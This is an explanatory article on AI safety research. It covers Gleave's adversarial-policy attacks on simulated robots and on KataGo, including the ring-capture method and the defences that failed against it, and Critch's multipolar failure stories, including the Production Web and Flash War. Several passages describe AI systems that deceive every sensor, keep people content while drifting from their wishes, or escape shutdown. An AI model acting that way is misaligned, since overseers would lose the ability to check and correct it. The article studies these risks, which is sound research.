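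In the running game, the adversary lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up or learned to block. The runner fell over without being touched, and the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The adversarial goalkeeper also lay on the ground. In sumo, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against the other two victims the adversary did worse than normal opponents.

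In at least two of the three games, an opponent's strangeness alone was not enough to confuse the victim. The team tested one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move at all. Each won less than 1% of games in the running and sumo environments, though they won as many as 30% to 50% in the penalty game.

The team then hid the adversary from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical value. The blindfolded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, but lost 78% of games against a normal blocker, compared with 47% when it could see. These results are good evidence that the adversary was winning through what the runner saw. They also mean that the players cannot be ranked from best to worst, because the normal blocker usually beats the blindfolded runner, which nearly always beats the adversary, which usually beats the runner that can see.

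The team also tried training the runner against the adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner no longer played well against a normal blocker. Mixing both opponents into the training mostly fixed that. The team then trained a new adversary against each retrained runner, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first. They blocked the runner by lying down where it would trip over them. Gleave and his colleagues took this as a sign that repeated training might eventually remove the stranger weaknesses.

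### What the robots showed about self-play

Self-play is meant to produce players that are hard to beat. If the runner and its training partner had reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy, no adversary could have won more often than the partner did, but the adversary won nearly twice as often. Gleave said on Filan's podcast, AXRP, that self-play explores only a small part of the space of possible opponents, so two players can share a weakness that training doesn't push either to fix. Filan asked whether much of self-play is just the two sides finding silly tricks against each other. Gleave expected that it was, though his results did not show this.

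They also didn't show exactly why the trick works. Gleave's best guess was that the players learn to react to small cues, such as which way a goalkeeper is facing, and that an extreme pose makes the victim react so strongly that it loses its balance.

CHAI's *International Conference on Learning Representations Accepts "Adversarial Policies"* (2019) reports that a leading machine learning conference accepted the paper and that *MIT Technology Review* later featured it. Gleave thought the paper had been received very well, partly because of the videos. Other papers of his that he considered just as important technically had received much less attention. He also thought people saw the work as being only about security, whereas he saw an attacker as a useful way to find failures that could also happen by chance. In his view, the OpenAI team had tested its players as carefully as anyone in the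 field.

Filan asked what this had to do with existential risk. Gleave answered that developers will need ways to test advanced systems before deploying them. He also hoped pointing out the problem would get other researchers to work on it. But he accepted that testing only rules out some bad systems. If a training method reliably produces bad ones, tests give researchers time to find a better one.

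Filan then asked whether future systems might be so different that today's failures tell us little about them. Gleave called this a legitimate concern, but replied that researchers who have seen surprising failures will keep looking for them. He added that the underlying problem is not specific to current networks, since any powerful learner that trains against too narrow a range of opponents could have it. He admitted that he had not attacked a truly state-of-the-art system. He would have liked to try something like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but expected that to be much harder because AlphaGo looks several moves ahead and can see the consequences of a stupid move.

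### The attack on Go programs

Gleave and a new group of colleagues tried this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They attacked KataGo, an open-source program that also looks ahead. Their first attack got it to pass too early under a particular set of scoring rules, and many Go players objected that this was a technicality. A later version is harder to dismiss. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo does not defend it in time. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It also worked on other strong programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

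Gleave was right that looking ahead does not make a program immune, though he had emphasized how much harder it would make an attack. The result also answers part of Filan's question, since the weakness was still present in a different kind of system that was far better than people at its task.

The team then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, trained it repeatedly against new adversaries, and replaced its network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. This result is worse than the one with the runner, where extra training had at least forced the adversary to behave more sensibly.

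Go should be an easy case for a defender, because the rules are fixed and the programs are already strong. It is less clear how much Go tells us about language models. In *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), FAR.AI, the non-profit Gleave co-founded, lists as a research question whether superhuman systems will be open to attacks like today's "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

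### The AXRP podcast

The interview with Gleave was the first episode of AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, which Filan launched in December 2020. The second was with Shah, on learning human biases, and the third was with Critch, on negotiable reinforcement learning. Filan says the aim is to get a sense of why a piece of research exists and how it might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. He usually starts with what the researcher did, then moves to more speculative questions, and he publishes a full transcript. The transcripts are long, and LessWrong's *AXRP* page lists a reading time of 107 minutes for an episode on AI control.

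In answering Filan's questions, guests sometimes raised problems that their papers had left out. *Adversarial Policies* reports that the attack worked much less well in a version of sumo with four-legged "ants" than with humanoid robots. It attributes this to the ant adversary controlling fewer of the numbers its victim sees, 15 instead of 24, which gives it fewer ways to confuse the victim. In the interview, Gleave added that ants are also much harder to knock over, because they have four legs and a low centre of mass. Either difference could explain the result. Filan suggested separating them by having an ant attack a humanoid. Gleave liked the idea but had not tried it, because his team had used only players that OpenAI had already trained, so that nobody could blame the result on bad training.

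The podcast had released 18 numbered episodes and one extra by the end of 2022. Several guests, including Kosoy, Turner, Grace, Ngo and Armstrong, had taken part in the arguments about value learning and coherence. Others explained whole research programmes, including Christiano, who discussed existential risk, and Hubinger, who discussed *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The transcripts drew little discussion on the Alignment Forum, where five of the nine for episodes 10 to 18 have no comments, but this is weak evidence of how many people listened.

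Filan has continued the podcast since leaving CHAI, releasing episodes less regularly and covering a wider range of subjects. In early 2026 he interviewed David Rein about how METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, Guive Assadi about giving AI systems property rights, and Caspar Oesterheld about games between programs that can read each other's code. Episode 50 of AXRP, from August 2026, is an interview with Eli Lifland about *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow.

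## Andrew Critch on existential safety and multipolar failure

Most of the research described so far is about one AI system and the people who build or use it. Critch, who had talked on AXRP about a single system serving people who disagree, thought researchers should pay far more attention to cases with many people and many systems. He first made the argument at length with David Krueger, who was then at the Université de Montréal.

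Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examine 29 research directions that might help prevent human extinction. They also introduce the term "prepotent" for an AI technology whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, in a way that no group of people could stop or reverse even if they all agreed to try.

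A system can be prepotent without being smarter than people at everything. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and machines that copied themselves too quickly for people to intervene would similarly be prepotent. A system might also be prepotent if it could outdo the world's best scientists and engineers, or talk nations into giving up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger avoid Bostrom's term "superintelligence" because his argument that people could not stop a superintelligence seems to assume that it is something like a rational agent. Their own argument does not need that assumption, so it does not depend on the dispute about coherence.

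Critch and Krueger think a prepotent system would probably be deadly unless its makers took great care. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, so most large changes to the planet would kill us, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. They compare a prepotent system made without regard for safety to a planet picked at random, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But developers do not pick their designs at random, and Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would be enough.

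### Why one person and one system are not enough

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation and classify it by the number of people and the number of systems. In single/single delegation, one person gives a task to one system. An institution can count as one person if it is united enough. In single/multi delegation, one person uses several systems, which may get in each other's way. In multi/single delegation, several people share a system and have to agree on what it should do. In multi/multi delegation, several people use several systems, so both complications apply.

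Most technical safety research was about the single/single case, but Critch and Krueger expected that a powerful system would not stay in that case for long. Outsiders would want a share of the control, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also sell copies, and rival groups would try to build their own systems. Solving the single/single case would therefore soon lead to many powerful systems working for different people.

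People might cope with this, as they did when countries agreed to ban ozone-damaging chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But competing firms' trading algorithms caused the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, and First World War generals did not understand how machine guns had affected their tactics. Critch and Krueger do not predict which way AI will go, but they argue that researchers should work on multi/multi delegation before anyone needs the answers.

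One of their examples shows how a disaster could happen without anyone building a dangerous system. A group deploys a powerful AI that lacks some key ability. Around the same time, another group publishes an algorithm, which the AI finds and uses to gain that ability. The AI is now prepotent, but neither group is solely responsible.

### Rating research areas

In November 2020 Critch turned these ideas into career advice. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gave each of ten existing fields scores out of ten for how much new contributions would help existential safety, how much a researcher would learn from working in it, and how neglected it was. By existential safety Critch meant preventing AI from posing risks as morally serious as human extinction. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

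Preference learning, the field that includes much of Shah's work on value learning, scored 1 for helpfulness. Computational social choice, which studies algorithms for making group decisions, scored 7, and research on holding people and institutions accountable for what their AI systems do scored 8. But multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI agents together, scored only 2, because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Interpretability scored 8 even though it is a single/single field, partly because rival countries could cooperate more easily if they could inspect each other's systems.

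Critch gave preference learning a low score partly because companies already want products that understand their customers, so they will pay for this work anyway. He also thought that progress on it, and on alignment in general, lets companies release powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties. He thought computer scientists could do more good by working on what the public and governments would demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years. For example, a company can easily dismiss a demand for fairness if nobody knows how to build a fair system, but this is harder once researchers have published a method.

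A commenter who had worked for a medical equipment company doubted that a lack of technology was holding back AI regulation. Regulators already require such companies to document every step of development, and they audit the records and can keep a product off the market. The commenter argued that they could treat AI companies the same way without any new research. This is a good objection where oversight means paperwork and audits, but enforcing a rule about how a system reasons would still require a way to check its reasoning.

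Christiano questioned the claim about faster releases. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better alignment research would lead to earlier releases but not more reliable ones. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, in which case better alignment research would also make their products safer.

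Shah argued that preference learning would help even if Critch was right about governance. For example, if the public demands that chatbots never trick people into thinking they are human, developers can comply only if they know how to train a system to behave that way. Shah also thought that he and Critch might agree about companies' incentives. He had put the risk of an existential failure of intent alignment at 10% if nobody made a special effort to prevent it, partly because those incentives were strong. But he was much more optimistic than Critch about how well ordinary governance would handle the rest.

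Filan liked the post but thought it treated demands for accountability as good by default. Established companies, for example, can capture their regulator and get rules that are lenient on them and hard on new competitors. Critch replied that the European Union's data protection law was valuable mainly because it had got governments to start deciding what technology companies may do with data. He agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

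Christiano also asked why existing institutions would not be enough. He argued that if a system can serve a person, it can serve a company or a government, and that AI systems representing people could take part in markets and democracies. Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everyone's power to act would not make society healthier and might bring on a disaster sooner. He said systems also had to fit into society, for example by being transparent and visibly fair. Kosoy was also not convinced that this should be the main focus, and asked for more detailed arguments. Critch pointed her to his next post.

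### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any one person or system causing it. "Multipolar" means that several AI-enabled powers exist rather than one dominant power. A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, tends toward the same result no matter which agents carry out its steps.

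Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to stop one person from going by talking the whole group out of it than by persuading that person alone. Critch thought the same might be true of some routes to extinction, and that aligning or shutting down a particular system would not be enough to block them.

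His main story is the Production Web. Companies start using software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can manage their staff for them. Companies that are slow to adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster and trade more and more with each other, until together they can build almost anything and need nothing from other companies. They replace nearly all their workers, who receive very generous retirement packages, and sell people cheap goods.

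These companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with little to audit. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time people are sure the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

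Critch then changes the details. Software might replace engineers before managers. Banks might automate and keep up, while governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. But some countries would relax their rules to attract business, and the others would have to follow or lose influence. The ending is the same each time, which makes the process agent-agnostic.

The process is robust because of what Critch calls a control loop, which is feedback that keeps a process on course, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Here the feedback is competition, since any company that slows down to keep people in charge loses business to a faster one. Critch wanted researchers to look for such loops so they could predict, and perhaps change, where a process is going without knowing who will carry out each step. He did not think all RAAPs were bad, and he supported a proposal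 for a competitive market in AI regulation.

A later reviewer thought the stories assumed too much efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. Both possibilities weaken the control loop, since the process is robust only if companies that hold back lose.

The process can also be fast. In Flash War, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to destroy the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. The outcome is much the same whether the system retaliates automatically or misinforms officials who have orders to retaliate. A more accurate detector would help, but so would the countries no longer relying on threats to deter each other.

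### Are the companies misaligned?

Kosoy and Christiano both thought the Production Web was a story about ordinary misalignment. Christiano asked why the shareholders would end up with nothing if the companies' AI systems were working for them. He argued that an aligned company would also automate and compete, but would use the proceeds for its owners. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories.

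Critch described how he thought the companies would drift. At first, an automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them, even though it may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to agree on it. Critch said such a system was still highly aligned with its board because it was following instructions.

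Christiano called it a central example of misalignment. Alignment research is supposed to prevent a system from keeping people content with its decisions while moving further from what they want, or from behaving well only when someone can check.

Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He thought it dangerous to round "almost perfectly aligned" up to "aligned", because small flaws add up. A system that gets each decision right with probability 0.9999 has practically no chance of getting a million independent decisions right. In the Production Web scenario, each board accepts a little less alignment to keep up with the others. Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, but he did not think the Production Web was even approximately aligned with its shareholders.

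Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were picturing different meetings. If a small team could fix the system in a couple of days, the system would be only slightly misaligned, and the problem would be that competition left no time for the fix. If correcting the system took almost as much work as training it, Christiano's description would fit better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected the meetings to get much harder as systems became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market.

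Kosoy gave a different reason for putting alignment first. Even if the first aligned systems were bad at cooperating, people could ask them to design better ones, and the systems would have a reason to become more cooperative themselves. In an earlier reply to Christiano, Critch had rejected relying on this. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start.

### Could governments stop it?

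Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that a few governments could stop the process. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of over $40 trillion at the time, and China's was over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These powers already regulate companies and fight wars for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would tell leaders that the race was about to kill everyone, including them and their families. A deal would be feasible because so few parties would be involved, and they could slow down somewhat without falling behind smaller rivals.

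Critch asked Shulman for a probability and gave his own. He put at least 10% on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity went extinct against its will, and at most about 3% on a single power taking over the world. Both estimates had fallen a lot over the previous three years because computer scientists had begun to discuss the harms of their work more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

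Shulman agreed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably would not. He argued that the story of competing company boards required extreme alignment failures in both governments and companies. He also thought his argument might fail if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

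One commenter offered a version of Flash War without such failures. In it, leaders hand military decisions to systems that mean well but bargain badly. The systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, the leaders agree, and a war starts that moves too fast for anyone to take back control. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to systems that could not forecast the danger. The commenter answered that leaders might see the systems do well at other tasks and wrongly assume they were good at this one. This is a gap in Shulman's argument, because the systems could give honest advice that was wrong.

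### Do power-seekers win?

Christiano also thought that competition would work too slowly to matter. Suppose most of the economy saves and reinvests 99% of its income, while one person saves only 95% and spends the rest on what they care about. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, this person's wealth has grown by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so their share of the world's wealth is about 69% of what it was. Christiano estimated that the share would fall by about half, so the smaller calculated loss strengthens his argument. He added that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

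Critch agreed that keeping people alive would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Within one of them, a subculture develops that cares more about efficiency and power. It makes its host culture more productive, but so gradually that no one is alarmed enough to call a meeting about it. By the time the host threatens its rival, the host's leaders can no longer control the subculture, and the rival lets a similar one grow to keep up.

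Christiano asked why the subculture would get ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest. In reply, Critch drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with the same values coordinate better than groups with mixed values. Power is a simple goal to share, so the power-seekers in both cultures might cooperate with each other better than the cultures did.

Christiano tested this on an imaginary widget industry in the United States and China. American firms that freely shared their methods with Chinese firms would do worse than those that charged for them, so competition would eliminate the sharing. Critch replied that highly automated companies would negotiate quickly and creatively, and could charge each other less when both gained. But ordinary companies do that too, and it does not explain why the industries would cooperate against the interests of their own countries.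 Critch's story depends on such an explanation, which he did not give in this exchange.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what new researchers should do. Critch expected companies to work hard to make AI do what they want, so he thought an extra researcher would do more good by working on cooperation. He stressed that he was not asking Christiano or other alignment researchers to stop their work. Christiano thought technical research on multi-agent systems was less useful than studying how people and institutions already cooperate.

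### Christiano's story and Shah's verdict

On 7 April 2021 Christiano published his own failure story, which he had written a few months earlier and was reminded to share by Critch's post. In the story, people use AI to check whether other AI systems are doing good work, which makes the checks harder to fool. But AI does a growing share of all work, and eventually the systems can deceive every sensor. The world looks fine while people lose control or die. Christiano said every machine in the story was misaligned, so he did not think it showed well-meaning systems failing because of how they interacted.

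Shah covered both stories a week later in issue 146 of the Alignment Newsletter. He found them similar and plausible. Critch's story emphasised a failure to coordinate and Christiano's a failure of intent alignment, but each required both failures, and fixing either would make the outcome much less likely. Shah guessed that an extra technical researcher would do somewhat more good by working on intent alignment, but thought that which problem the researcher found interesting mattered more. Critch agreed emphatically with the last point. Shah said Critch had convinced him that settling which kind of work was better was not very important.

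Later reviewers split along similar lines. One called the RAAPs post among the most important ever written on how AI could go wrong, because it showed that a catastrophe does not require one agent to take over the world. This reviewer had made everyone they mentored study it. Another agreed that the post had shown such problems were possible, but thought the biggest dangers came from agents and called the post a distraction from them.

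### Later work on gradual loss of control

Critch returned to the subject in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI that he wrote with Stuart Russell. They classify risks by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people are united, and whether they act deliberately. One category covers harm from technology with so many creators that none is clearly accountable, as in the Production Web.

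In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch explained his move into medical AI in similar terms. He feared that industries that do not need people would gradually push them out, and hoped that a strong industry devoted to human health would help prevent this.

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, including Critch's ARCHES co-author Krueger, developed a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without people's work and participation. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came with them, and losing it in one area makes it harder to defend in the others. Critics have answered much as Christiano and Shulman answered Critch, arguing that people whose AI systems really served them would learn what was happening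 and could use those systems to stop it.

LessWrong authors were still linking to Critch's RAAPs post in 2026, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (January) and *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (March).
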